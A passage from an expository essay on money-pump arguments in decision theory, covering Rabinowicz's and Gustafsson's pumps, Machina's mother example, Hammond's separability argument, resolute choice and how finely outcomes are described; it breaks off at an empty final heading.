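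This affects the figures in Dunbar (2024), *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*. Dunbar calculated the exploiter's profit between successive months for about 11,000 American households from 2001 to 2011. The profit was positive for 30 to 40% of them in an average month. Dunbar treats every positive profit as an inconsistency, but the festive shopper's preferences are consistent and still give a positive profit. The 30 to 40% is therefore an upper limit on the share of households whose purchases were inconsistent from one month to the next.

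Dunbar also criticises the earlier test for price errors because it adds a random error to each price, which allows the true price to be negative. Dunbar prefers to read the figures as the cost of changing one's preferences. On that reading, much of what the index measures is not a money pump, since a pump requires stable preferences.

### Would the victim catch on?

A reader who commented on *Money pumping* expected people to say that they would catch on after a round or two and stop trading. If the dean's candidate did that, the dean could take at most $120. The reader answered that other exploiters could take over once they knew the candidate's preferences, and spread their offers over several years. Ten exploiters running two rounds each would take $1,200.

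Exploiters can succeed by taking turns only if the candidate has learned to avoid the dean but still has the same preferences. Chu and Chu's participants learned more than that, since they also gave consistent answers about new bets. But they lost their money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss, so the connection was easy to see. It would be much harder to see if exploiters took turns over several years.

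People seem to learn less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues had participants trade repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited individual inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not disappear.

Loomes and colleagues think that people meet obvious money pumps mainly in everyday confidence tricks. They suggest that people avoid these more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences. Such a habit protects people however many exploiters there are, but it fails when the offer comes from someone the agent has reason to deal with, as the candidate does with the dean.

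Another reader suggested that the agent could watch for an overall loss. This would expose the dean quickly, because the candidate's money falls by $60 a round while the contract stays the same. In the die game, however, luck alone typically moves the agent's winnings by about $360,000 in either direction over 1,000 games, which hides the weak pump's loss of $13.40. To notice that pump, the agent would have to separately track what it would have had without trading.

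## Testing an agent who foresees the trades

Only the dean knows the three offers in advance, so a candidate who loses $60 could blame the dean's better information instead of their own preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires the agent to know the whole series beforehand, including what the exploiter will offer after a refusal. In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs suggested the looser condition that the exploiter must behave as the agent expects. Under either condition, the tester should give the agent a complete list of the offers and then keep to it.

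The list makes a difference only if the agent uses it. Under myopic choice, an agent judges each offer as if it were the only choice it will ever make. The candidate in the original story chooses this way, so would lose the $60 even with the list.

An agent who chooses naively looks at everything it could end up with, picks an acceptable result and sets out towards it, without asking whether it will later change course. With circular preferences no result is best, so Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes a result only if some alternative is preferred both to that result and to everything that result is preferred to. The rule excludes paying to keep A, since keeping A for free meets both conditions, but allows A, B and C. A candidate who aims for B accepts the dean's first two swaps. The candidate must then choose between B and a soured A, and pays for A after all.

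An agent that uses backward induction first predicts what it would choose at the last offer, then uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start. This method assumes that only the options still open matter to a choice, a rule known as decision-tree separability.

### Working the standard pump backwards

In the bare version of the dean's pump, the candidate pays only for the last swap, here $20, and any refusal ends the series. Besides the loop A > B > C > A, the candidate prefers A less $20 to B, and C to A less $20. The table starts with the last offer:

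| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A less $20 for B | A less $20 | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A less $20 | C | Refuse |
| First: C for A | C | A | Accept |

In the second row, if the candidate accepted B, they would then pay to exchange it for A. So they are choosing between A less $20 and C, and they prefer C. They therefore accept the first trade, refuse the second and keep C without losing anything. If the dean charged $20 for the first swap too, he would make an ordinary sale, since the candidate prefers C to A even at that price.

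Foresight also stops the weak pump in the die game. The agent can see that if the die shows 34 or less, it will pay to move the switch back to the sure setting. Paying the first cent would get it nothing, so it leaves the switch alone.

Both agents are as inconsistent as before. The candidate's preferences still form a loop, and the agent in the die game still violates independence, so a tester who stopped here would pass both by mistake.

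### An exploiter who does not take no for an answer

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way to exploit an agent with foresight in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His exploiter is persistent. The dean offers the same three trades, but repeats any offer the candidate refuses, and stops after three offers in total. What the candidate hears next therefore depends on the contract they hold:

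| Offer | Contract held | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A less $20 | B | Accept |
| Third | C | B | C | Accept |
| Third | A | C | A | Accept |
| Second | C | A less $20 | B | Accept |
| Second | A | B | C | Accept |
| First | A | A less $20 | B | Accept |

Refusing no longer lets the candidate keep C. If they hold C and refuse the second offer, the dean offers B again and they take it. Accepting at once leads to A less $20, which they prefer to B, so they accept. The same reasoning applies to every other offer. The candidate makes all three trades and pays $20 for the contract they started with. Each trade is advantageous in itself, so this is a strong pump in Armstrong's sense, and it also works on myopic candidates.

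However, the argument depends on a questionable assumption. The candidate has to predict what they would do after a choice that the table marks as a mistake, such as refusing the first offer. Backward induction assumes that they would still choose rationally, and trust themselves to keep doing so, even after that irrational choice.

Without that assumption, the pump can fail. Suppose the candidate predicts that if they accept the first trade, they will foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C, but that if they refuse it, they will end up with B. They prefer B to C, so they refuse. Given these predictions, accepting the first trade would have been irrational, and the foolish refusals would have happened only if they had accepted it. The candidate therefore does nothing irrational, and the dean collects nothing.

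Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, avoids the problem by replacing backward induction with dominance. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can trade a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a small charge for one of A. Each trade is an improvement whatever the agent does about the other two, so it doesn't need to predict its own choices. If it accepts all three, it ends up with the same goods and less money.

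This pump requires goods that come in units, and the agent's preferences for an extra unit must not depend on how many it already has. The dean could not use this pump, because nobody can hold three full-time jobs at once. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that accepting one trade must not affect how the agent chooses later. Otherwise, an agent that became irrational after the first trade might refuse the others because it wanted them.

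### Paying to end the offers

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own solution is the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate again starts with A. The dean first offers to let them keep A for $20. If they refuse, he offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, he offers to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
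| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| First: A less $20 for A | A less $20 | B | Accept |

The candidate would take C if the dean got as far as offering it. They prefer B to C, so they would take B when he offered it. They prefer A less $20 to B, so they pay $20 at the start. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The prescribed choice ends the game at every offer, which is why this pump needs weaker assumptions than the one with repeated offers. The candidate only has to be rational, and trust themselves to be rational, at points they can reach without making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction:

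1. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. The candidate then remains rational when the dean offers B.
2. Suppose that refusing B is rational as well. The candidate then remains rational when the dean offers C, and would take it.
3. But the candidate prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational after all. They would take B.
4. The candidate prefers A less $20 to B, so refusing to pay was not rational either.

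The proof never depends on what the candidate would do after an irrational choice. The same method fails for repeated offers, where the candidate faces further decisions whether they accept or refuse the first offer. To show that refusing is a mistake, we would need to know that accepting leads to A less $20. But if accepting might itself be a mistake, we cannot rule out that the candidate would behave foolishly afterwards.

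*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes an earlier set-up that avoids the questionable assumption, but its agent misses a bonus instead of paying. In the dean example, the candidate holds A and can exchange it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a bonus. They would refuse the last trade, since they prefer C even to A with the bonus. Working backwards, they would refuse the second trade to keep B, and so refuse the first to keep A. They miss the bonus they could have had by accepting all three trades, but the dean gains nothing. The Upfront Money Pump replaces the missed bonus at the end with a payment at the beginning.

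Under Armstrong's definition, the Upfront Money Pump is not a money pump, because the first trade, from A to A less $20, is neither indifferent nor advantageous in itself. The candidate accepts it only because of what they expect to happen if they refuse. They still end up with the same holdings as in a strong pump: the original contract, less the charge, with no lottery drawn. Armstrong's definition suits agents that judge each trade alone, but to test an agent with foresight, the tester has to compare the outcomes of accepting and refusing.

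A myopic candidate is safe from the Upfront Money Pump. They see no reason to pay for a contract they already have, and they refuse B because they prefer A. They then accept C and leave without losing anything. The results depend on how the candidate chooses as well as on what they prefer:

| Pump | Candidate judges each offer alone | Candidate works backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pays to get A back | Keeps C, pays nothing |
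| Repeated offers | Pays to get A back | Pays to get A back |
| Upfront | Takes C, pays nothing | Pays to keep A |

A tester who does not know how an agent chooses should therefore run more than one pump, each as a separate test. The puzzle blog Futility Closet, in *Express* (2025), mentions a newer paper, Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025). The paper's title indicates that it offers one pump for all these types of agent. Minimally sophisticated agents work backwards but trust their own rationality only at points they can reach without a mistake.

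### A million dollars in one payment

The exploiter can get more than $20. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series into what Gustafsson calls the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each time the agent refuses, the exploiter offers the next option for one cent less: B for $1,000,000.01, C for $1,000,000.00, A for $999,999.99, and so on down to A for 3 cents, B for 2 cents and C for 1 cent. An agent that refuses every offer keeps A for free.

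The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would pay 1 cent for C because it prefers C to A. It would rather have B for 2 cents than C for 1 cent, and A for 3 cents than B for 2 cents. Each earlier offer costs one cent more, but the agent prefers its item to the one in the next offer. The same reasoning applies back through all 100,000,002 offers, so the agent accepts the first one.

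The dean can therefore cause a large loss without repeated rounds. Instead of running 100 rounds to take $6,000, he can list 300 offers in steps of $20, starting with A for $6,000 and ending with C for $20. He then has to make only the first offer to collect the full $6,000.

As with repeated rounds, the candidate must keep the same preferences however much the options already cost. The candidate must also believe that the trader would make all the later offers, and be able to reason through them.

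The long list is also the fair way to collect from the candidate more than once. If the dean takes $20 to stop and then returns with new offers, the candidate will have paid without knowing the whole series. The amount doesn't matter for Gustafsson's purposes, though. Burros objected in 1974 that money pumps might cause only negligible losses, and Gustafsson answers, following Schick, that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

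### Can the candidate refuse to pay?

Some philosophers object that the candidate can't really choose to keep A for free at the first offer, because they cannot make their later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for someone with these preferences. But he argues that the preferences are at fault, since the loop in them is why the candidate can't count on refusing later.

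In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed defended a rule called self-regulation. An agent that follows it avoids, where it can, any option that could rationally lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list of results. The candidate would never pick A less $20 from a list that includes A for free, so they would not pay if they followed the rule.

Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, so refusing to pay is irrational for this candidate. Ahmed answers that such an agent still keeps its money. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking what rationality requires. But it matters to a tester who wants to know whether an exploiter could profit, since the Upfront Money Pump fails to exploit an agent that self-regulates.

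Gustafsson therefore designed another pump for these agents. The agent holds a lottery with equal chances of A, B and C, and the exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for a small payment. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer, for a larger payment, to exchange the agent's prize for the one it prefers (C for A, A for B or B for C). The agent would accept in every case, so refusing leads to the same equal chances of A, B and C at a higher price. The agent therefore makes the small payment at the start. It would have picked neither result from the full list of outcomes, but self-regulation forbids only what the agent can avoid, and here it cannot avoid both.

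### Paying before the draw, or before the news

In Gustafsson's pump against violations of independence, the agent also pays first. Applied to the die game, the pump starts with the switch on the risky setting, which the agent prefers before the roll. The exploiter offers to leave it there for a cent. If the agent refuses and the die shows 34 or less, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to the sure setting for free.

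The agent knows that it would accept that later offer, so refusing to pay would leave it with a 34% chance of $24,000. It prefers a 33% chance of $27,000, even after paying a cent, so it pays the cent to keep the switch where it already was.

Unlike in the original weak pump, the agent has its original ticket back and is a cent poorer before anyone rolls the die. A tester who looked only at the holdings would count this as a strong pump, even though the agent's preferences are transitive. This result does not contradict Armstrong's theorem that transitive agents are immune to strong pumps, because paying a cent for one's own ticket is not an advantageous trade by his definition. When the agent foresees the trades, a tester can no longer tell which axiom has failed by checking whether a lottery was drawn.

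Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply the method to people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Suppose one urn is known to hold equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds the two colours in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet on red from the first urn to a bet on red from the second, and likewise for black.

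The exploiter plans to tell the agent whether the two balls match. If they match, both bets on red win or lose together, so the agent no longer prefers one to the other. If they differ, red from the unknown urn wins exactly when black from the known urn does. Since the agent's preferences are complete, there are two cases to consider:

- If the agent would then like black from the known urn at least as much as red from it, it would like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known one.
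- If it would like red from the known urn at least as much as black from it, it would like black from the unknown urn at least as much as black from the known one.

Either way, there is a colour for which the agent prefers the known urn now but will lose that preference whatever it learns. The exploiter starts the agent with the bet on that colour from the known urn, minus one cent so that the agent will definitely want to swap it after the news. For another small payment, the exploiter offers to withhold both the news and the swap. The agent foresees that it would otherwise end up with the bet on the unknown urn, so it pays to keep its current bet.

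This pump works on agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, and it needs only the weaker form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that many objections to inferring that agents are irrational because they can be exploited still have to be answered. They also note that the argument needs a companion result showing that agents with suitable preferences cannot be exploited this way.

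### Endless series of better offers

The most direct challenge to that companion result is an endless series of offers. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers to exchange A for A plus $1, then A plus $1 for A plus $2, and so on. The agent can refuse any offer and keep the money it has so far. But if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay $1 more.

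Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all ends up with A minus $1. The agent's preferences seem faultless, so if they can be exploited too, money pumps cannot show that circular preferences are irrational.

An agent who foresees the trades can avoid the penalty in a long series, as long as there is a last offer. If there were ten offers and the penalty applied only to someone who accepted all ten, the agent would refuse the tenth and keep $9. Without a last offer, the agent can't use backward induction, because that reasoning starts from the final choice.

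Gustafsson replies that backward induction still cannot require the agent to accept every offer. Suppose it did. At the first offer, the agent would predict that it would accept all the others, so accepting would leave it with A minus $1, while refusing would leave it with A. It should then refuse the first offer, which contradicts the supposition.

Showing that the agent is not even permitted to accept all the trades requires an extra principle, which Gustafsson calls preventative backward induction. It forbids an option that could rationally lead to an outcome worse than any the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting all the trades were permitted, accepting the first could lead to A less $1, while refusing it guarantees A. The principle would then forbid accepting the first trade, which contradicts the assumption.

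These arguments show that the agent should not accept every offer, but they do not establish when it should stop. It can't always take the first opportunity to end the series, because the exploiter could begin by offering to go away for 50 cents. Gustafsson sketches an answer in which the agent discards any reason for acting that it would no longer find compelling later. A plan to stop at $1,000 fails this test, because when the agent gets there, paying the next dollar is as attractive as paying the last one was. The agent still has a good reason to keep A for free, so it refuses to pay either the 50 cents or the first dollar.

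This agent gives up a sure gain, and Gustafsson accepts that. Whatever the agent does, it misses some amount it could have had, so missing a gain cannot in itself be a sign of irrationality. He counts only exploitation as such a sign, where the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. By that standard, the candidate who pays $20 to keep A fails the test, but the candidate who misses the bonus in Rabinowicz's set-up does not.

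## Agents who stick to plans or care about what might have happened

The second trade in a weak pump works only if the agent ranks the prizes the same way before and after the draw. The reader who objected to this assumption under *Money pumping* suggested that Armstrong made it because an agent that satisfies independence would become inconsistent over time if its ranking changed with the draw. But the reader argued that an agent that violates independence has to change its ranking as events occur, or it will abandon its own plans.

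In the die game, such an agent pays a cent before the roll to move the switch to the risky setting. If the die shows 34 or less, it then prefers the 33/34 chance of $27,000 to the sure $24,000, so it refuses the second trade. It would have taken the sure money if offered the same two options with no roll beforehand.

Armstrong conceded a different way out in the post itself. An agent that violates independence can look ahead, see that the exploiter will try to pump it, and compensate. In such situations it behaves as if it satisfied independence, which Armstrong called "arbitraged independence". The two escapes leave the agent with different tickets:

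| How the agent chooses | Before the roll | After a roll of 34 or less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone | Pays for the risky setting | Pays for the sure setting | A 34% chance of $24,000, less one or two cents |
| Looks ahead | Keeps the sure setting | Keeps the sure setting | A 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Changes its ranking with the draw | Pays for the risky setting | Keeps the risky setting | A 33% chance of $27,000, less one cent |

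The agent that looks ahead pays nothing but has to give up the ticket it prefers, while the agent whose ranking changes gets that ticket for a cent.

### Machina's mother

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents whose ranking of options depends on the risks they have already run. His best-known example, adapted from one by Peter Diamond, is a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and a treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright.

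These preferences violate independence. Let A be Abigail getting the treat and B be Benjamin getting it. Since the mother likes A and B equally, independence requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with B. The first mixture is the coin toss, ½A + ½B, and the second is just B, but she prefers the toss.

Suppose the coin lands on heads, so Abigail is due the treat. If the mother considers only what she can still do, she faces the same choice as before the toss, and she prefers another toss to giving Abigail the treat. An exploiter could sell her that toss for a cent. If the coin lands on heads again, Abigail gets the treat. If it lands on tails, the exploiter suggests giving it to Abigail anyway, and the mother doesn't mind. Either way, Abigail gets the treat, as she would have without the trades, and the mother has lost a cent.

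This is a weak pump by Armstrong's definitions, because a lottery is resolved between the two trades. But the exploiter can repeat it immediately, since each new set-up requires only another coin toss.

A mother who remembers the first toss won't pay, because Benjamin has had his chance and after heads she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. In Machina's view, a risk that an agent has borne still matters once it is over. The agent has a single ranking of whole plans and uses it to judge its remaining options together with the risks it has already borne.

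At 12:05 in the die game, an agent of this kind compares $24,000 after a 66% risk of getting nothing with a 33/34 chance of $27,000 after the same risk. Before the roll, these options were a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, and the agent still prefers the second. Its ranking of plans has not changed, even though its choice at the switch differs from its choice between 1A and 1B.

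A drawback of this consistency is that two people with the same tastes and the same amount of money could choose differently at the same switch only because one of them had faced a roll at noon. The agent also needs a rule for how far back to look, since everyone has faced many risks before.

### Hammond's argument and decision-tree separability

The economist Peter Hammond defended the opposite view in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He started from what he called "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory, that the value of an act lies in its consequences. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thought that working out its implications could settle much of the controversy over principles such as independence.

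Hammond represents a decision problem as a tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for the possible results of chance events. He imposes two conditions. In any later part of a tree, the agent should choose as it would if the tree began there. And if two trees make the same consequences available, the agent should choose the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange the decisions. In the die game, independence follows in three steps:

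1. After a roll of 34 or less, the agent has to choose between 1A and 1B. By the first condition, it chooses as it would if there had been no roll.
2. In a second version of the game, the agent has to fix the switch before noon. It can get the same consequences as in the first version, so by the second condition it chooses the same setting. This choice is between 2A and 2B.
3. The agent must therefore choose the sure setting in both versions or the risky setting in both. An agent that strictly prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A does neither.

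*On The Independence Axiom* accepts a result of this form but points out that it requires both conditions. An agent that gives up the first can violate independence and still carry out its plans. Hammond (2022) returned to the subject in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, with an argument that covers all finite decision trees, including the parts that remain after earlier moves. He regards it as an advance on the 1988 paper.

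The disputed condition is close to Gustafsson's decision-tree separability, the rule that what is rational at a decision depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Gustafsson notes that this rule is weaker than Hammond's principle, so someone could accept the rule and still reject Hammond's argument.

The weak pump needs separability for the second trade. The agent makes the first trade because it prefers 2B to 2A, and at that point no branch of the tree has been ruled out. After the roll, the tester expects the agent to pay for the sure setting because it preferred 1A to 1B when there was no earlier roll. Without separability, the tester can't assume that the agent still has that preference at 12:05.

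The dean's strong pump also relies on the rule. When the dean makes his last offer, the candidate has to choose between contract B and contract A for another $20. By separability, it makes no difference to this choice that they once held A for free.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum question, asks why Gustafsson assumes that agents have no memory. Separability requires less than that. The candidate may remember the earlier trades and learn from them, for instance that the dean doesn't keep his word, but can't treat the loss of an option as a reason in itself to refuse a later one.

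### Paying a cent to prevent an offer

An agent that looks ahead escapes the original weak pump, but not Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, in which it starts with the risky setting and pays a cent before the roll to prevent a later offer of the sure $24,000. The table compares the three plans it could follow:

| First die | Second die | Probability | Refuse every offer | Pay the cent | Refuse to pay, then swap |
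|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 34 | 1 to 33 | 0.33 | $27,000 | $27,000 less 1 cent | $24,000 |
| 1 to 34 | 34 | 0.01 | Nothing | Nothing, less 1 cent | $24,000 |
| 35 to 100 | Not rolled | 0.66 | Nothing | Nothing, less 1 cent | Nothing |

In every row, the agent that pays ends up a cent poorer than if it had refused every offer. It pays because it compares the last two columns. It doesn't believe it would stick to the plan in the column before them.

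*On The Independence Axiom* claims that an agent that predicts its own choices is immune to money pumps, since it never forms a plan that it will later abandon. The Independence Money Pump is a counterexample, because the agent plans to pay for a ticket it already has and then carries out that plan. The essay admits that such an agent may have to settle for an inferior plan, but in this case the agent is exploited by following the inferior plan.

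Neither Armstrong nor Gustafsson discusses how the strong and weak definitions apply to this pump. Judged by holdings alone, it would be a strong pump, but Armstrong's general definition excludes it because the payment isn't advantageous in itself.

The exploiter may be able to collect again before the roll by taking the cent and then threatening to make the same offer after all. The agent would have the same reason to pay as before, and could keep losing cents for as long as the threats continued. But it wouldn't have known the whole series in advance, so it could blame its losses on the exploiter's better information.

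If the agent knows that it will have to pay 500 times to keep the offer away, it compares its ticket less $5 with a 34% chance of $24,000. An agent that would give up at most $10 to have the risky ticket instead of the sure one will pay the $5, but it would refuse to start a series of 2,000 payments, which would total $20. The exploiter can therefore collect up to $10 from an informed agent this way before it needs a new game.

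The candidate with circular preferences faces no such limit. The dean can repeat the loop as many times as he likes in his list of offers, and the candidate will pay more to avoid a longer list. So although the Independence Money Pump restores the agent's holdings, as a strong pump does, its set-up limits how much it can take from an informed agent, as in a weak pump.

### Resolute choice

The agent in the Independence Money Pump could keep its ticket for free if it could count on itself to refuse the $24,000. Edward McClennen described such "resolute" agents in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent considers the whole decision tree at the start, adopts the plan it likes best, and carries it out even where it would choose differently without the plan. Here it refuses to pay, and then refuses the swap.

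A resolute agent also stops the original weak pump. It pays a cent to move the switch to the risky setting and leaves it there. It makes the same choices as Machina's agent, but at 12:05 it may want to take the $24,000, whereas Machina's agent no longer wants to.

Resolving to stick to a plan helps an agent that violates independence more than one with circular preferences. The agent in the die game has transitive preferences between lotteries, so it has a favourite plan before the roll. The dean's candidate has no favourite among A, B and C. They can resolve to keep A and lose nothing, but they prefer C to A, so their preferences don't explain why they should adopt that plan.

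*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the psychological feasibility of resolute choice as a fundamental problem. It addresses this by requiring less of the agent, who only has to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well however chance turns out, and better in at least one case.

In the table above, refusing every offer dominates paying the cent. Refusing to pay and then accepting the swap is not dominated, because it yields $24,000 when the second die shows 34. An agent that only avoids dominated strategies can therefore keep its cent and still take the sure $24,000 at 12:05. It gives up the ticket it prefers, but it never has to turn down the sure money to stick to a plan.

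### Choosing against a present preference

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might be resolute and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. On the simplest account, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. If it still prefers the $24,000 after taking all of that into account, it has no reason left to refuse.

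In 1996, the philosopher David Gauthier suggested that the agent should instead ask whether following the plan is better than what it could have expected if it had never adopted the plan. At 12:05, the plan gives the agent a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Before the roll, it could have expected only a 34% chance of $24,000 without the plan. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, answers that this comparison is out of date by 12:05, when the alternative to the plan is $24,000 for certain.

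*On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute choice to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome but was the best one to make at the time. Many such commitments involve a promise to someone else or a reputation for reliability, and the damage to these would count among the consequences of breaking the commitment. Nobody is relying on the agent in the die game, so the comparison supports resolute choice there only if the agent has a reason to follow a plan even when breaking it would harm no one.

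The essay's main example is a gambler who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. The essay treats this gambler as resolute because they evaluate the whole series of bets at once and then follow the resulting strategy. But if each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The gambler's preferences within such a series then satisfy independence, so the gambler never has to choose against a later preference. The example therefore doesn't show that doing so is rational.

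*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book, rejects separability because of what it calls updatelessness. An updateless agent chooses by considering all the ways events could have gone, including those it now knows did not happen. The post argues that agents can succeed in some decision problems only by choosing this way. Gustafsson could accept this and still deny that each choice is rational when the agent makes it, just as he accepts that self-regulating agents may keep their money. The argument will mainly persuade readers who already judge a choice by the results of the whole policy it belongs to.

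### Changing preferences or removing options

A resolute agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that it wants to follow the plan at every later step. Gustafsson considers this a success for the money-pump argument, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, there was something wrong with the original ones.

He adds that adopting a plan in this way is an extra option at the start, which the original decision problem didn't include. If we include it, we can also attach a cost to it, and if that cost is high enough, the agent will prefer to keep its old preferences. The exploiter can then proceed as before.

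Machina's agent can answer the first objection. Its ranking of whole plans doesn't change, so it has no original preferences to give up. It prefers the risky setting at 12:05 because it takes into account the risk it ran at noon. Gustafsson would have to show that a past risk shouldn't count.

On another account, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people can usually break their plans. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, but sailing past them tied up is a different option from sailing past them free. An exploiter could offer the die game to an agent that has no way to bind itself, or could charge the agent for a way to do so.

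### Sunk costs

An agent might also care about sticking to its plans, or about not being exploited. Suppose the candidate faces the dean's last offer. They generally prefer A less $20 to B. But they might prefer having B and not having been exploited over having A less $20 as the victim of a money pump, in which case they refuse the offer.

Gustafsson replies that the candidate has by then lost the chance to keep A for free. This loss is a sunk cost because no later choice can reverse it, and the candidate can now have only B or A less $20. If you want more money, it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but it need not be irrational to pay once you can no longer have it for free. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1993 against the rule that rational agents ignore sunk costs, and Gustafsson cites a later rebuttal by Steele.

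In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A, so the candidate hasn't lost anything yet when they decide whether to pay. They could refuse because they wish to avoid exploitation, without appealing to sunk costs. Gustafsson answers that once they refuse to pay, the dean can no longer exploit them, so their ordinary preferences will lead them to take B. They can foresee that they won't keep A, so they should regard it as already lost.

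This answer works against a candidate who cares only about being exploited. A candidate who cares about sticking to the plan would still refuse B, because accepting it would break the plan. Gustafsson replies, crediting the philosopher John Broome, that merely having adopted a plan in the past is no reason to follow it now. The candidate preferred C to A when they made the plan and still does. Gustafsson doesn't see why having made the plan should also matter.

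### Keeping a plan when nothing is better

The mildest form of resolute choice is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent does prefer to depart, but it can help an agent with a preferential gap, such as a person who can't compare an apple with an orange. After swapping the apple for the orange, this person can decline to pay a cent to swap back, since they don't prefer the apple at that price.

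In a forum discussion of a similar policy, Gustafsson objected that the agent has no reason at the later choice to rule out the apple minus a cent. The orange isn't better, and it should no longer matter to the agent that it once had the apple for free.

Both sides can be right, because Gustafsson argues against the claim that rationality requires the agent to keep the orange. He accepts that an agent can follow the policy without violating separability, since keeping the orange is also permissible. An agent that always keeps the orange will never pay to get the apple back, so the exploiter collects nothing, even if paying would have been rationally permissible.

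### How finely to describe an outcome

Many of these disputes are about what belongs in the description of an outcome. Gustafsson answers Machina's example by including fairness in the description. The mother evidently cares about fairness, or she wouldn't prefer the toss. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is therefore a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. After heads, the mother can prefer the fair outcome without considering branches that are no longer open. If the outcomes are described this way, her preferences needn't violate independence.

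In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain the same preference by suggesting that a 50% chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. If a 50% chance is worth 0.6 treats to each child, the toss is worth 1.2 treats, while giving the treat to either child outright is worth only one. They think it is rational, but not rationally required, to value chances this way. They leave open whether the chances belong in the description of the outcomes.

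An agent that values chances may rank two plans differently even though they lead to the same prizes in every case. A tester therefore can't assume that the agent will treat the die game like a single-draw ticket with the same odds. Bradley and Stefánsson add that such an agent will sometimes want to avoid information. The mother, for example, might not want to know how the coin landed until she has committed herself to the result, and an exploiter could charge her for not telling her.

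If agents could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices could violate any axiom. The candidate could claim that the full professorship the dean gave them at the start differs from the one they bought back later. The apparent loop would then contain four options, which the candidate could rank without a cycle.

Gustafsson limits how finely outcomes can be distinguished by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Broome had suggested distinguishing two outcomes exactly when rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson objects that some outcomes may be so different that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Broome's rule would then count them as the same, because rationality would not permit a preference either way.

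Under Gustafsson's rule, fairness can count as part of an outcome if caring about it is rational. Neither sticking to a plan nor avoiding a money pump can count for its own sake. Relief from worry seems to qualify because worry is unpleasant, so an agent that pays to be rid of it gets something for its money.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* gives another example. Someone pays $1 to move from city A to city B, then $1 to move back, and does this 1,000 times. They have spent $2,000 and are back in city A, so their preferences look circular. But they may care about the journeys, in which case they bought 2,000 journeys for $1 each.

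A tester can check for this by offering the whole series as a package. The traveller who enjoys the journeys will pay $2 for a round trip, but the dean's candidate would presumably refuse to pay $60 for three swaps that leave them with the contract they started with.

The Independence Money Pump needs a different check, because an agent might pay the cent just to be left alone. The tester can replace the later offer with one that the agent would certainly refuse, such as $1 in exchange for the 33/34 chance of $27,000. An agent that still pays is paying to be left alone, so its payment in the original game may have had nothing to do with independence.

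Gustafsson acknowledges that his limit departs from purely formal decision theory, which doesn't restrict what an agent may care about. A tester can't use the formal axioms to decide whether fairness, relief or loyalty to a plan belongs in an outcome. But without a limit, the tester could hardly compare the agent's choices. If every outcome includes the full history of offers that led to it, "$24,000 after refusing to pay a cent" can't occur in a game where nobody asks for a cent. The tester could then infer nothing about what the agent will do at 12:05 from its answer to the question about 1A and 1B.

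## What passing or failing the test shows

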